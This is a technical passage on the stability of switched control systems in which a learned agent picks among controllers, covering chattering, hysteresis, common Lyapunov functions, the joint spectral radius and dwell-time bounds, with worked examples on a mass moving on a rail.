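Chattering can also occur at a boundary that the state would normally move away from. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, De Priester and Sanfelice (2025) study a point on a line with targets at −1 and 1. One controller steers to the left target and the other to the right, and the agent picks whichever has the higher learned value. Between the targets, the switching boundary is at zero. With exact measurements, the point reaches a target from every simulated start.

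Now suppose the measurement is wrong by 0.3 and the error changes sign at each decision, 20 times a second. A point at −0.01 appears to be at 0.29, so the agent chooses the right target and the point moves to about 0.03. It then appears to be at −0.27, so the agent chooses the left target and the point moves back to about −0.01. The cycle repeats, and the point reaches neither target even though both controllers work.

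The policy in this example has two more boundaries, near −1.6 and 1.6. No chattering occurs at either because both controllers push the point in the same direction there, so it keeps moving even when the agent picks the wrong controller.

An error that alternates so regularly is close to a worst case. With independent random errors, the point would probably drift away from zero after a while, but the delay can be enough to do harm. De Priester and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and must pass an obstacle on the left or the right. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the sideways position, the vehicle crashed into the obstacle when it started on the centre line, but passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side.

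De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) explain in *MultiHyRL* that more training cannot remove the problem. Suppose a policy uses only the current measurement, and goes left around the obstacle from some starting points and right from others. Its choice must change somewhere in between, and noise near that boundary can reverse it. If the policy varies continuously, it instead steers straight ahead from some states. Training with noisy measurements may make the policy more robust elsewhere, but it doesn't remove the boundary or these states. De Priester and colleagues expect the same difficulty when an agent chooses among options. A robot equally far from two suitable boxes may keep switching between them.

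### Hysteresis

Giving the switching rule memory solves this problem. With *hysteresis*, the threshold for switching depends on which controller is already on. In the example with two targets, the agent could switch to the right target only when the measurement exceeds 0.4, and to the left only when it falls below −0.4. If the measurement error is at most 0.3, the point's true position is above 0.1 when the agent switches to the right. Switching back would require the position to be below −0.1, but the right-hand controller moves the point to the right, so the agent switches at most once.

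The gap between the thresholds must be more than twice the largest error, because the measurement can be too high at one switch and too low at the next. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents for scientific work, turns this into a bound on the number of switches. Let w be the gap, η the largest error, and T the total up-and-down movement of the true signal. The number of switches is then at most

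1 + T/(w − 2η).

If the true signal does not move at all, noise alone cannot cause a switch followed by a switch back.

De Priester and colleagues build hysteresis into a learned policy. They first train an agent as usual and find the *critical points*, near which trajectories go in opposite directions. They divide the states into two regions that meet at these points, then extend each region by running the system backwards from the critical points, so that the regions overlap. They train a new policy for each region, starting from the original agent. A stored variable records which policy is active, and it changes only when the measured state leaves that policy's region.

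In the obstacle task, the new system passed the obstacle from every tested start, including the centre line. A vehicle that started 0.055 to one side went left or right depending on the initial value of the stored variable. The second task was to move a point around a circle to a target. With noise, the original policy got stuck directly opposite the target, but the new system did not.

De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If the error can have either sign, the overlap must be wider than twice that magnitude. The circle meets both conditions, with an overlap of about 0.8 radians and noise of 0.1. For the obstacle, they show only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, also with noise of 0.1, so the simulated successes are better evidence there than the stated condition.

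The method also requires someone, or some algorithm, to locate the critical points. In 2024, de Priester and colleagues extended it to any number of obstacles, provided the obstacles are far enough apart that the vehicle has only one in view at a time. In 2025, de Priester and Sanfelice presented a supervisor that predicts how the state will evolve instead of using overlapping regions. It keeps the current controller on until it predicts that another will be significantly better. They prove, under stated conditions, that this prevents Zeno behaviour and that the system converges despite bounded noise.

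A fixed hold interval can also work, but only if it is long enough. In the two-target example, suppose the noise affects the choice of target but not the controller. The agent could mistakenly choose the right-hand target from as far left as −0.3, and the point must then pass 0.3 before a second mistake becomes impossible. Moving that far takes about 0.62 seconds, 12 times the interval between decisions in the simulation.

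Recent designs use hysteresis similarly. The controller in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) turns on one part of its control law when the tracking error exceeds an upper threshold and turns it off only when the error falls below a lower one. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) uses overlapping regions because arbitrarily small noise could make a simple switch fail, even though such a switch would otherwise be enough to bring the robot to its path and keep it there.

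Hysteresis has drawbacks. With thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1, the system dx/dt = −sign(x) no longer chatters at zero, but it moves back and forth across the band forever, switching every 0.2 seconds. *Limit Sets and Global Bifurcation Structure in Planar Control Models* (2026) studies two linear modes with two separate switching lines and finds similar repeating orbits among the possible outcomes. A cautious rule may also fail to switch when it should. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), one controller swings up a pendulum on a cart and another balances it. The first handover rule was too restrictive, and in one run the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the switching region.

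Hysteresis limits how often the agent switches, but this alone does not make the system stable. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches (a dwell time), because the signal that triggers them needs time to cross the band. The proof assumes that the state already stays within a bounded set. In the example of the mass on the rail, the agent switches at most once every 0.8 seconds, but the swing still grows until the mass hits the wall. To guarantee stability, the dwell time must be long enough for each mode to dissipate the energy that the switch adds.

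### Random actions as a switched system

The same theory can cover an agent that chooses its control input directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) let a robot learn by sampling random actions, and convert each one into a safe command. Their simplest example is a point whose position s must stay at or below zero. They introduce a *slack variable* μ, the remaining distance to the limit, so that s + μ = 0 whenever the point is safe. The states that satisfy this equation form the *constraint manifold*, which is a line here.

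The sampled action can move the system only along the manifold, where motion towards the limit slows as the slack approaches zero, so no sampled action can carry the system across the limit. With one choice of the slack equation, an action of size one moves the system towards the limit at a speed of 0.71 when it is one unit away, and at 0.10 when it is a tenth of a unit away.

Liu and colleagues' first safety proof assumes that the control input varies smoothly with the state. A randomly sampled input does not, because the same state can produce a different action each time. They therefore treat each sampled action as a separate mode. The system stays in that mode until the next control step, when the agent samples another action and the system switches modes.

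They then need a function that never rises in any of these modes. Let e = s + μ be the deviation from the manifold, and V = ½e². The controller includes a term that pulls the system back, and the sampled action has no component in that direction, so

de/dt = −λe and dV/dt = −λe²,

where λ is a positive constant. The action does not appear in either equation. V therefore serves as a common Lyapunov function for every action the agent might draw, and the fixed control step provides the minimum time between switches that their theorem requires. They conclude that every trajectory that starts close enough to the manifold approaches it.

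The theorem they rely on covers a finite set of modes, while a policy that samples from a continuous range can produce a new mode at every step. This gap seems harmless here, because V falls at the same rate whatever the action. Switching between just two controllers was enough to make the mass on the rail unstable, but any number of random actions is safe if the same function decreases under every one of them.

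The proof requires an accurate model of the robot, and motors strong enough to carry out the safe command. When the model's errors are bounded, Liu and colleagues prove only that any violation of the constraint stays bounded. A limit on position alone isn't enough for a plant like the rail, where the push changes the velocity first and the position only later, so in such cases they add the velocity to the constraint. On the rail, the constraint could require that the speed towards the wall, in metres per second, never exceed the distance from the wall in metres. The mass could then pass the mark at no more than half a metre per second.

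## Conditions for stability under arbitrary switching

Most proofs that a library of controllers is stable under arbitrary switching rely on a common Lyapunov function, a single function that decreases whichever controller is active. If one exists, no sequence of switches can make the system unstable.

### One function for every mode

Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, states exactly what it means for such a function V to fall in every mode. There must be one continuous function W, positive away from the target, such that in every mode

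dV/dt ≤ −W(z) for every state z other than the target.

V must also grow without bound as the state moves away from the target, so that the sublevel sets of V are bounded. If such a function exists, the state converges to the target under every switching signal.

Only one mode is active between switches, so V decreases there. The state does not jump at a switch, so V doesn't either. V therefore decreases the whole time, and the state never leaves the sublevel set in which it started. Starting closer to the target gives a smaller set, which proves stability.

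To prove convergence, suppose V stayed above some positive level ε forever. The state would then stay in the region where V lies between ε and its starting value, where W is at least some positive number m. V would fall by at least m every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V falls below every positive ε, and the same bound on the time this takes holds for every switching signal. The argument does not depend on the order or timing of the switches, or on why the agent made them.

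If the library is finite and V falls strictly in every mode, there is always a single W that works for all of them. If there are infinitely many modes, there may not be. Suppose an agent controls dx/dt = −ax and may choose any positive a. The function x² falls in every mode. But if the agent sets a to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, for one second each, x never drops below 1/e (about 37%) of its starting value.

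All the modes must also have the same target. A controller that steers the mass to x = 1 cannot have a common Lyapunov function with the soft controller, because the first controller moves the mass away from the mark, where V is zero.

### The rail with strong damping

Let c = 2. Neither energy is a common Lyapunov function even with this much damping. At x = 1, v = −1, for example, the soft energy still rises under the stiff controller. Adding a term in xv solves the problem:

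V = 4x² + 2xv + v² = 3x² + (x + v)²

V is positive everywhere except at the target. Under u = −kx − 2v its rate of change is

dV/dt = (8x + 2v)v + (2x + 2v)(−kx − 2v) = −2kx² + (4 − 2k)xv − 2v².

For the soft controller (k = 1) this is

−2x² + 2xv − 2v² = −x² − v² − (x − v)²,

and for the stiff controller (k = 4) it is

−8x² − 4xv − 2v² = −2V.

Both are negative away from the target, so the library is stable under arbitrary switching.

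The same calculation gives a guaranteed convergence rate. V falls at exactly 2V in the stiff mode and at a rate of at least 0.268V in the soft mode, so under any signal V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.268t). A mass released from rest at x = 1 starts with V = 4. Since 3x² never exceeds V, the mass is within five centimetres of the mark once V is below 0.0075, which takes at most 23 seconds. The soft controller alone reaches the goal region in 4.7 seconds. The bound is loose because it assumes the slowest rate of decrease at every moment, but the state never stays where that rate applies.

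### The matrix inequality

Finding V by hand is rarely practical for a larger plant. When the modes are linear, a computer can search for one. Write each mode as dz/dt = Aᵢz, where Aᵢ is a matrix, and look for a quadratic function V = zᵀPz. Its rate of change in mode i is zᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)z, so V is a common Lyapunov function if

P is positive definite and AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is negative definite for every i.

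A symmetric matrix P is *positive definite* if zᵀPz is positive for every nonzero z, and *negative definite* if zᵀPz is negative for every such z. On the rail with c = 2, P has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). The matrix AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) for the soft controller, and (−8, −2) and (−2, −2) for the stiff one.

Engineers call these conditions *linear matrix inequalities* because P enters each of them linearly. If two matrices satisfy them, so does their average. The solutions therefore form a convex set, and standard optimisation software can find a solution or show that none exists. Shorten and colleagues explain that there is no solution exactly when there are positive semidefinite matrices Xᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of all AᵢXᵢ + XᵢAᵢᵀ is zero. If such matrices exist, a weighted sum of the rates of change of V must be zero, so the rates cannot all be negative.

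Solvers become ineffective when the library is very large, and they cannot handle an infinite one directly. For that case, Shorten and colleagues describe a method that draws modes at random and adjusts P after each draw. If a common quadratic function exists, the method converges to one with probability 1. Solvers also give little insight into why a search failed, so a designer who wants to know how much damping to add needs a formula.

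### Mixtures of modes

If V falls in two modes, it also falls in every mixture of them, dz/dt = αA₁z + (1 − α)A₂z with α between 0 and 1, because its rate of change there is a weighted average of two negative rates. Mixing the soft and stiff controllers gives a controller with k between 1 and 4, so with c = 2 the agent can set k anywhere in that range and change it arbitrarily often. In fact, the function above falls for every k between 0.54 and 7.46.

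Mixtures also describe sliding motion, in which the state moves along the boundary between two modes at a weighted average of their velocities. A guarantee for arbitrary switching therefore still holds when a learned policy causes sliding, even though the state then follows neither mode.

Shorten and colleagues report that this holds in general for linear modes: the switched system is exponentially stable exactly when the system with all mixtures is. An unstable mixture consequently rules out stability, since rapid switching can follow a mixture as closely as one likes. Take these two modes:

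- dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y
- dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = 4x − y

Each mode is stable on its own, with both eigenvalues equal to −1. In an equal mixture of the two modes, dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = 2x − y, so a state with x = y grows like e^t. An agent that alternates between them fast enough produces almost the same growth.

### An exact test for two modes

Shorten and colleagues show that two stable modes with two state variables have a common quadratic Lyapunov function if and only if neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue. This makes it possible to check whether the function exists without searching for it.

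If A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative eigenvalue −λ, then the matrix A₁ + λA₂ is singular, so some mixture of A₁ and A₂ holds a state other than the target fixed. No common Lyapunov function, quadratic or not, can decrease at that state. On the rail, the eigenvalues of A₁A₂⁻¹ are 1 and 1/4 for every c, so this problem does not arise.

That leaves A₁A₂, which has rows (−4, −c) and (4c, c² − 1). Its trace is c² − 5 and its determinant is 4, so its eigenvalues satisfy

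λ² − (c² − 5)λ + 4 = 0.

They are real only if c² − 5 is at least 4 or at most −4. If c is 3 or more, both are positive, which does no harm. If c is 1 or less, both are negative. The soft and stiff controllers therefore have a common quadratic function exactly when c exceeds 1. For two controllers with gains k₁ and k₂ and the same damping, the calculation gives

c > |√k₂ − √k₁|,

which for the rail is √4 − √1 = 1. Shorten and colleagues discuss a pair with gains 2 and 10 and damping 2, for which an approximate frequency method found no sign of a sustained oscillation. Since √10 − √2 = 1.75, the exact test proves that this pair is stable under arbitrary switching.

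For the soft and stiff controllers, one formula gives a suitable function for every c above 1:

V = (2 + c²/2)x² + cxv + v²

The Lyapunov function's rate of change is −cx² + 2xv − cv² in the soft mode and −4cx² − 4xv − cv² in the stiff mode. Both are negative definite when c is above 1, but neither is at c = 1.

No other quadratic function does better at c = 1. Any such function has the form V = px² + 2qxv + rv². At x = 1, v = 1, the soft controller changes V at the rate 2p − 2q − 4r. At x = 1, v = −2, the stiff controller changes V at −2 times that rate, so the two rates cannot both be negative, whatever p, q and r are.

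Shorten and colleagues know of no comparably simple test for more than two modes in the plane. However, if every set of three modes shares a quadratic Lyapunov function, then all the modes share one.

### The worst switching pattern

The lack of a common quadratic function does not mean that switching can make the swing grow. Checking that requires the most harmful signal.

The worst signal is the destabilising pattern of the previous section, soft on the way out and stiff on the way back. No alternation of the two controllers carries the mass further out or returns it to the mark at a higher speed. If the swing shrinks even then, it shrinks under every other signal. (If some signal stops the mass from swinging at all, the mass creeps back to the mark.)

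Let t₁ be the time from the mark to the turning point and t₂ the time back. By the formulas of the previous section, each half-swing multiplies the speed by

2e^(−c(t₁ + t₂)/2).

The factor 2 is √4/√1, the gain in speed from switching to the stiffer pull at the turning point. The exponential is the loss from damping. The table lists the result for several values of c.

| Damping c | Half-swing (s) | Speed multiplied by | Stable for every signal | Common quadratic function |
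|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.29 | 1.59 | no | no |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 1.28 | no | no |
| 0.632 | 2.19 | 1.00 | borderline | no |
| 0.8 | 2.17 | 0.84 | yes | no |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.68 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2.21 | 0.22 | yes | yes |

The pair is stable under arbitrary switching when c exceeds about 0.632, but no quadratic function proves this for c between 0.632 and 1. A designer who accepts only quadratic certificates would therefore specify 58% more damping than the plant needs. At c = 1, where quadratic functions first fail as c decreases, the pair is still far from unstable, since even the worst switching pattern removes about a third of the speed in each half-swing.

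Balde, Boscain and Mason (2008), in *A note on stability conditions for planar switched systems*, extend this analysis to every pair of stable linear modes with two state variables, which settles the question for such pairs. They distinguish four cases: the modes share a quadratic function, a mixture of them is unstable, the system is on the borderline between stability and instability, or none of these holds and stability depends on the worst trajectory. For that trajectory they give a growth factor, which reduces to the formula above on the rail.

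An example from Lin and Antsaklis has the form of a pair of rail controllers with damping c = 1 and gains of 0.06 and 1.94. The square roots of the gains differ by 1.15, which is more than the damping, so the pair has no common quadratic function. Lin and Antsaklis cite a piecewise quadratic function as proof that the pair is still stable. This is consistent with the worst switching pattern, under which each half-swing multiplies the speed by 0.58.

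### Libraries that are stable by construction

A designer can also choose the controllers so that no search is necessary. The simplest case is a library whose matrices commute, meaning that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. The final state then depends only on the total time the agent spends in each mode. For example, three seconds of mode 1 and five of mode 2 give the same result however the agent divides and orders them. Over an infinite time, the total for at least one mode must be infinite, and that mode takes the state to the target.

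Consider a cart on a flat floor whose motors set its velocity directly, so that each controller treats the two coordinates separately. Controller 1 shrinks x at rate 1 and y at rate 3, while controller 2 shrinks x at rate 2 and y at rate 1. Narendra and Balakrishnan found a way to construct a common quadratic function for such libraries, which Liberzon describes. One solves

A₁ᵀP₁ + P₁A₁ = −I, then A₂ᵀP₂ + P₂A₂ = −P₁,

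where I is the identity matrix, and continues in the same way through the library. The last P is the answer. For the cart, the first equation gives x²/2 + y²/6, and the second gives V = x²/8 + y²/12. Starting with controller 2 gives the same V.

Two different controllers of the form u = −kx − cv never commute on the rail. A weaker condition is enough, though, and it fits the rail well. Consider the family

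u = −ax − (1 + a)v, with a > 0,

which includes u = −2x − 3v and u = −4x − 5v. Let w = x + v. Then

dw/dt = −aw and dx/dt = −x + w.

The equation for w does not involve x, so w shrinks to zero whichever a the agent picks, as long as a stays above some positive minimum. The position x follows a stable equation with a disturbance w that decays to zero, so x goes to zero too. If a is at least 2, the function x² + (x + v)² is a common Lyapunov function for the family.

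A library of linear modes is *simultaneously triangularisable* if one change of coordinates makes every mode's matrix upper triangular. The last variable then evolves by itself, and each earlier one depends only on itself and on later ones. If the modes are also stable, they have a common quadratic Lyapunov function. According to Liberzon, control engineers have turned this result into a design method, with an algorithm that searches for gains that make the closed loops triangular in the same coordinates.

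We can check whether such coordinates exist without finding them. The *commutator* AB − BA measures how far two matrices A and B are from commuting. The *Lie algebra* of the library consists of all weighted sums of its matrices, their commutators, the commutators of those, and so on. It is *solvable* if repeatedly replacing it with the commutators of its members leaves only zero after finitely many rounds. A classical theorem of Lie then guarantees the triangular coordinates. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse used this in *Stability of switched systems* to prove that a solvable Lie algebra guarantees a common quadratic function. For a finite library, the check takes finitely many steps.

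The algebraic condition is fragile. If the damping gain in u = −4x − 5v is really 5.01, the triangular coordinates no longer exist, although x² + (x + v)² still decreases in both modes. Liberzon and colleagues point out that a common quadratic function still works when the matrices have small errors, while the algebraic condition generally fails. A designer can therefore use the algebraic structure to find a function, and should then check that function against the expected errors.

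Agrachev and Liberzon later extended the result to some Lie algebras that combine a solvable part with rotations, and proved that the Lie algebra alone cannot establish stability in any other case. For example, the rail's soft and stiff matrices generate all two-by-two matrices for any positive c, so the Lie algebra is the same at c = 0.2, where switching can make the swing grow, and at c = 2, where it cannot.

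### Every stable library has a common Lyapunov function

A common Lyapunov function is a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. Molchanov and Pyatnitskiy proved that if linear modes are stable under arbitrary switching, they have a common Lyapunov function, though it may not be quadratic. Liberzon notes that similar *converse theorems* hold for nonlinear modes, provided that one bound on convergence covers all switching signals.

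Linear modes meet that requirement automatically. If every switching signal brings the state to the target, a single exponential bound covers all of them, so no signal can take arbitrarily longer than the others to converge from the same start. Liberzon credits this result to Angeli.

For the rail, the worst trajectory gives the missing function. At c = 0.632, the trajectory under the worst switching pattern neither grows nor shrinks, so it traces a closed curve in the plane of x and v. If the mass leaves the mark at one metre per second, the curve crosses the axes at x = ±0.66 and v = ±1. Let V be the factor by which this curve must be scaled to pass through the current state. With any larger c, the extra damping carries the state inward across the scaled curve in both modes, except for an instant at v = 0, so V falls along every trajectory. *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear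 Switched Systems* (Mason, Boscain and Chitour, 2004) constructs a function in this way for every stable pair in the plane.

In higher dimensions the worst trajectory is generally unknown, and engineers have to choose a type of function to search for. One type is *piecewise quadratic*, with different formulas in different regions. Let c = 0.96, slightly too little for a single quadratic function, and take

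- V = 2.5x² + 1.4xv + v² where x and v have the same sign;
- V = 2.5x² + 0.7xv + v² where they have opposite signs.

The formulas agree on the axes, so V does not jump. The hardest cases are the soft controller on the way out and the stiff one on the way back, and the rates of change there are

−1.4x² + 1.656xv − 0.52v² and −2.8x² − 3.672xv − 1.22v².

Both are negative for every x and v other than zero, which proves that the pair is stable. Functions of this form, with the regions divided by the axes, work for c as low as 0.949. Getting closer to 0.632 requires more regions.

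*Piecewise linear* functions have level curves that are polygons, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Molchanov and Pyatnitskiy proved that a function of this type that proves stability exists for every stable linear library, so a search for one can always succeed in principle, but nobody knows in advance how many faces it will need. In 2007, Shorten and colleagues judged the available algorithms practical only for two or three state variables.

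Polynomials have the same drawback. Mason and colleagues prove that every stable linear library has a polynomial common Lyapunov function, but that no fixed degree is enough for all libraries, even for pairs of modes in the plane. The closed curve on the rail makes this plausible, because it consists of arcs from two different controllers and its curvature jumps where they meet. The level curves of a polynomial bend smoothly, so the polynomial needs a higher and higher degree to approximate these jumps as the library approaches the borderline. The same result holds for piecewise polynomials if both the degree and the number of pieces are limited. A failed search therefore proves only that this type of function was too simple, not that switching is dangerous.

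### The joint spectral radius

Computers act in steps, and for discrete time there is a single number that decides stability. In discrete time each mode multiplies the state by a matrix, z(k+1) = Aᵢz(k). For one mode, the state shrinks to zero if the largest eigenvalue magnitude, the *spectral radius*, is below one. For a library, Jungers defines the *joint spectral radius* ρ as the largest long-run growth per step that any sequence of modes can produce:

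ρ = lim sup, as p → ∞, of max ‖A_(i₁) A_(i₂) … A_(iₚ)‖^(1/p),

where the maximum is over all sequences of p modes and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The system is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ is below one.

In practice, one bounds ρ from below and above. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) explains that the k-th root of the spectral radius of any product of k modes is a lower bound, because the agent can repeat that product forever. The largest factor by which any mode can stretch the state in a single step is an upper bound.

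In one simple library the two bounds meet. For some positive number a, let

- mode 1 take (x, y) to (a(x + y), ay);
- mode 2 take (x, y) to (ax, a(x + y)).

Both eigenvalues of each matrix equal a, so either mode alone is stable whenever a is below one. Applying one mode and then the other multiplies the state by a² times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose spectral radius is 2.618. Taking the square root over the two steps gives a lower bound of 1.618a on the joint spectral radius ρ. Neither mode can stretch a vector by a factor of more than 1.618a, so ρ = 1.618a exactly. With a = 0.6, ρ is 0.971 and the state converges under every switching sequence. With a = 0.65, ρ is 1.052, and an agent that alternates between the modes makes the state grow by about 5% per step on average.

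### What no algorithm can decide

The bounds rarely meet this early. With two modes there are about a million products of 20 steps, and it is not known in advance how long the products must be for the bounds to meet.

Shorten and colleagues collect several results on how hard the problem is. Tsitsiklis and Blondel proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius of every finite library in polynomial time. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that it is undecidable whether ρ is at most one, even for libraries of two modes. Kozyakin had already shown that no finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the stable pairs, even for two-by-two matrices in discrete time.

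Undecidability is a limited obstacle for a designer because the difficulty arises only at exactly ρ = 1. If ρ is below one, there is a length at which every product shrinks every vector, and a computer search through longer and longer products will eventually detect this. If ρ is above one, the search will eventually find a product with spectral radius above one. It might run forever only if ρ = 1. When Shorten and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether any algorithm could always decide if ρ is below one. For a large library, running time is a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

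In discrete time, some libraries are stable under every repeating switching signal but not under arbitrary switching. This happens only in the borderline case ρ = 1. If every repeating signal is stable by the same fixed margin, arbitrary switching is also safe. Because there are infinitely many repeating signals, an engineer who simulates some of them can find instability but cannot prove stability.

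### Several functions at once

Because exact answers can be so expensive, engineers compute upper bounds on ρ and stop when one falls below one. The discrete-time version of the matrix inequality, that AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P is negative definite for every i, gives one such bound, but it can be far too high. Let

- mode 1 take (x, y) to (ax, ax);
- mode 2 take (x, y) to (ay, −ay).

Either mode produces two coordinates of equal size, which is a times the size of one of the old coordinates. Each step therefore multiplies the larger of |x| and |y| by at most a, so the library is stable under any switching for every a below one. However, a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists only for a below 0.707.

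Using one quadratic function per mode closes this gap. Jungers gives the condition that AᵢᵀPⱼAᵢ − Pᵢ is negative definite for every i and j. If the agent uses mode i, the value of zᵀPᵢz before the step is then larger than the value of every zᵀPⱼz after it, including the one for the agent's next mode. The largest of the functions zᵀPᵢz is therefore a common Lyapunov function. In the example, zᵀP₁z and zᵀP₂z can be as close as one likes to x² and y². This method requires more inequalities, four instead of two for two modes and a hundred instead of ten for ten modes, but they are still linear in the unknown matrices, so the same software solves them.

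*Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions* (2011) generalises this with a diagram. Each node carries its own function, and each arrow carries a mode, or a short sequence of modes. An arrow from node i to node j with mode A stands for the inequality

Vⱼ(Az) ≤ γVᵢ(z),

where all the functions scale in proportion to z. The diagram is *path-complete* if every possible sequence of modes appears along some path of arrows. Whatever the agent chooses, there is then a path that matches its choices, and the value of the current node's function shrinks by at least the factor γ along each single-mode arrow. It follows that ρ is at most γ. A common Lyapunov function corresponds to a diagram with one node and an arrow from it back to itself for each mode, and the condition that Jungers gives corresponds to one node per mode. An engineer whose search fails with a small diagram can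 try a larger one, at the cost of more unknown functions and more inequalities.

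## Stability when switching is slow enough

With c = 0.2, the soft and stiff controllers have no common Lyapunov function, but the pattern that makes the swing grow needs two switches every 2.29 seconds. If the agent had to wait longer between switches, friction would have time to remove the energy that the switches add. Shorten and colleagues note that, in general, a system that switches slowly enough between stable modes stays stable. The *dwell-time problem* is to find how slow the switching must be.

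### How long is long enough

Give each mode i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ. Two numbers then decide how long the agent must wait. The first is a rate λ at which every function falls while its own mode is active:

dVᵢ/dt ≤ −λVᵢ.

The second is a factor μ, at least one, that limits how much the value can rise when the agent switches from any mode i to any mode j:

Vⱼ(z) ≤ μVᵢ(z) for every state z.

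Follow the value of whichever function belongs to the active mode. Holding a mode for τ seconds multiplies the value by at most e^(−λτ), and the next switch multiplies it by at most μ. One hold and one switch together multiply it by at most μe^(−λτ), which is below one exactly when

τ > ln μ / λ.

If every hold is longer than this, the value shrinks from each switch to the next and the state converges to the target, whatever order the agent uses the controllers in. If μ = 1, all the functions are the same, so the controllers share a common Lyapunov function and the agent does not need to wait between switches.

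A finite library of stable linear modes always has suitable values of λ and μ, so some dwell time guarantees stability. Lin and Antsaklis add that a long enough dwell time preserves any decay rate slower than that of the slowest mode. For nonlinear modes, a suitable μ may not exist. For example, if one mode's Lyapunov function grows like x² and another's grows like x⁴, their ratio has no upper limit, so no single μ works for every state.

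### The rail with light damping

The energies of the two controllers won't do here, because they stop falling for an instant at every turning point and so have no fixed rate. A small correction removes the problem. For c = 0.2, let

W = (v + 0.1x)² + (k − 0.01)x².

Write w for v + 0.1x. The equations of motion become

dx/dt = w − 0.1x, dw/dt = −(k − 0.01)x − 0.1w.

When we differentiate W, the terms in xw cancel, which leaves

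dW/dt = −0.2w² − 0.2(k − 0.01)x² = −0.2W.

So W falls at exactly λ = 0.2 in both modes, each with its own k.

The two functions differ only in the coefficient of x², which is 0.99 for the soft controller and 3.99 for the stiff one. A switch from soft to stiff therefore raises W by at most

μ = 3.99/0.99 = 4.03,

and the worst case is a switch at w = 0, very near a turning point. The required dwell time is

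ln 4.03 / 0.2 = 1.394 / 0.2 = 7.0 seconds.

The growing swing is consistent with this calculation. Over a half-swing of 2.29 seconds, friction reduces W by 37%, and the switch at the turning point multiplies it by 4. W therefore grows by a factor of 2.53, which is the square of 1.59, the factor by which the speed grows.

Seven seconds is more than the rail needs, because that figure assumes every switch is as bad as the worst one. A switch from stiff to soft never raises W. Since the two kinds of switch alternate, at most every other switch raises W, and the decay over two holds only has to offset one increase by a factor of 4.03. That halves the requirement to about 3.5 seconds per hold.

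If the agent alternates the controllers every 2.2 seconds, the swing grows by about 11% in each 4.4-second cycle. The shortest dwell time that makes the rail stable is therefore between 2.2 and 3.5 seconds.

Requiring a dwell time also rules out some switching signals that keep the system stable. Alternating every hundredth of a second is stable, for example, because the mass then moves almost as it would with k = 2.5. The calculation can also give a dwell time when none is needed. With c = 0.8 the rail is stable under arbitrary switching, but the same type of function gives a dwell time of 1.9 seconds, or 0.95 if only the soft-to-stiff switches count. The calculated dwell time is sufficient, but it depends on the chosen functions, and better functions may give a shorter one.

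### Average dwell time

An occasional early switch need not matter if the agent waits longer at other times. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, made this exact. A switching signal has *average dwell time* τₐ if the number of switches in any interval of length t is at most

N₀ + t/τₐ.

The constant N₀, called the *chatter bound*, allows for bursts of switching. With N₀ = 5 and τₐ = 10 seconds, the agent may make five switches in quick succession, but no more than 11 in any minute. Setting N₀ = 1 gives an ordinary dwell time.

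The earlier argument carries over. After time t the value of the active function is at most

μ^(N₀) e^(−(λ − ln μ/τₐ)t)

times its starting value. The exponent is negative when τₐ exceeds ln μ/λ, the same threshold as before. Hespanha and Morse proved for stable linear modes that the system is exponentially stable when switching is slow enough on average, and that one exponential bound covers all signals with the same N₀ and τₐ.

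The limit applies to every interval, which stops an agent from saving up switches. Lin and Antsaklis instead count switches only from time zero, so with τₐ = 7 an agent could go 700 seconds without switching and then make a hundred switches almost at once. If nothing disturbs the system, W has shrunk so far by then that the proof still holds. But if something knocks the mass just before those switches, the earlier wait no longer helps.

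### When a permitted burst hits the wall

The factor μ^(N₀) does not affect whether the state converges, but it allows a large excursion first. Suppose the wall is again at x = −0.5, with c = 0.2. The mass starts at the mark with the soft controller on, moving away from the wall at 0.4 metres per second. If the agent keeps that controller on, the mass gets no further than −0.25 on its way back. With the stiff controller alone, it would reach only −0.16.

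Suppose instead that the agent switches to stiff at the turning point, switches back to soft 0.81 seconds later as the mass passes the mark, and never switches again. The mass passes the mark at 0.64 metres per second and would reach −0.55 without the wall. A chatter bound of two permits this signal however long the average dwell time is.

A system can be stable despite bursts of fast switching because the definition of stability lets us choose the starting states after fixing how large a deviation we allow. If bursts can multiply a deviation by ten, we start ten times closer to the target to stay within that limit. The unsafe region is fixed, so a safety proof has to bound how far the state strays during a burst.

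A strict dwell time allows such a proof on the rail. Suppose the soft controller is on at the start, and let W₀ be the initial value of its function. While that controller is on, x² is at most W₀/0.99. Switching to the stiff controller raises W to at most 4.03W₀, but the stiff function gives x² a weight of 3.99 instead of 0.99, so the bound on x² is unchanged. After seven seconds, W is back to W₀ or less, and the agent may return to the soft controller. So if W₀ is below 0.2475, the mass never reaches the wall, whatever the agent chooses. At the mark, this allows a speed of up to 0.49 metres per second, which covers the start in the example.

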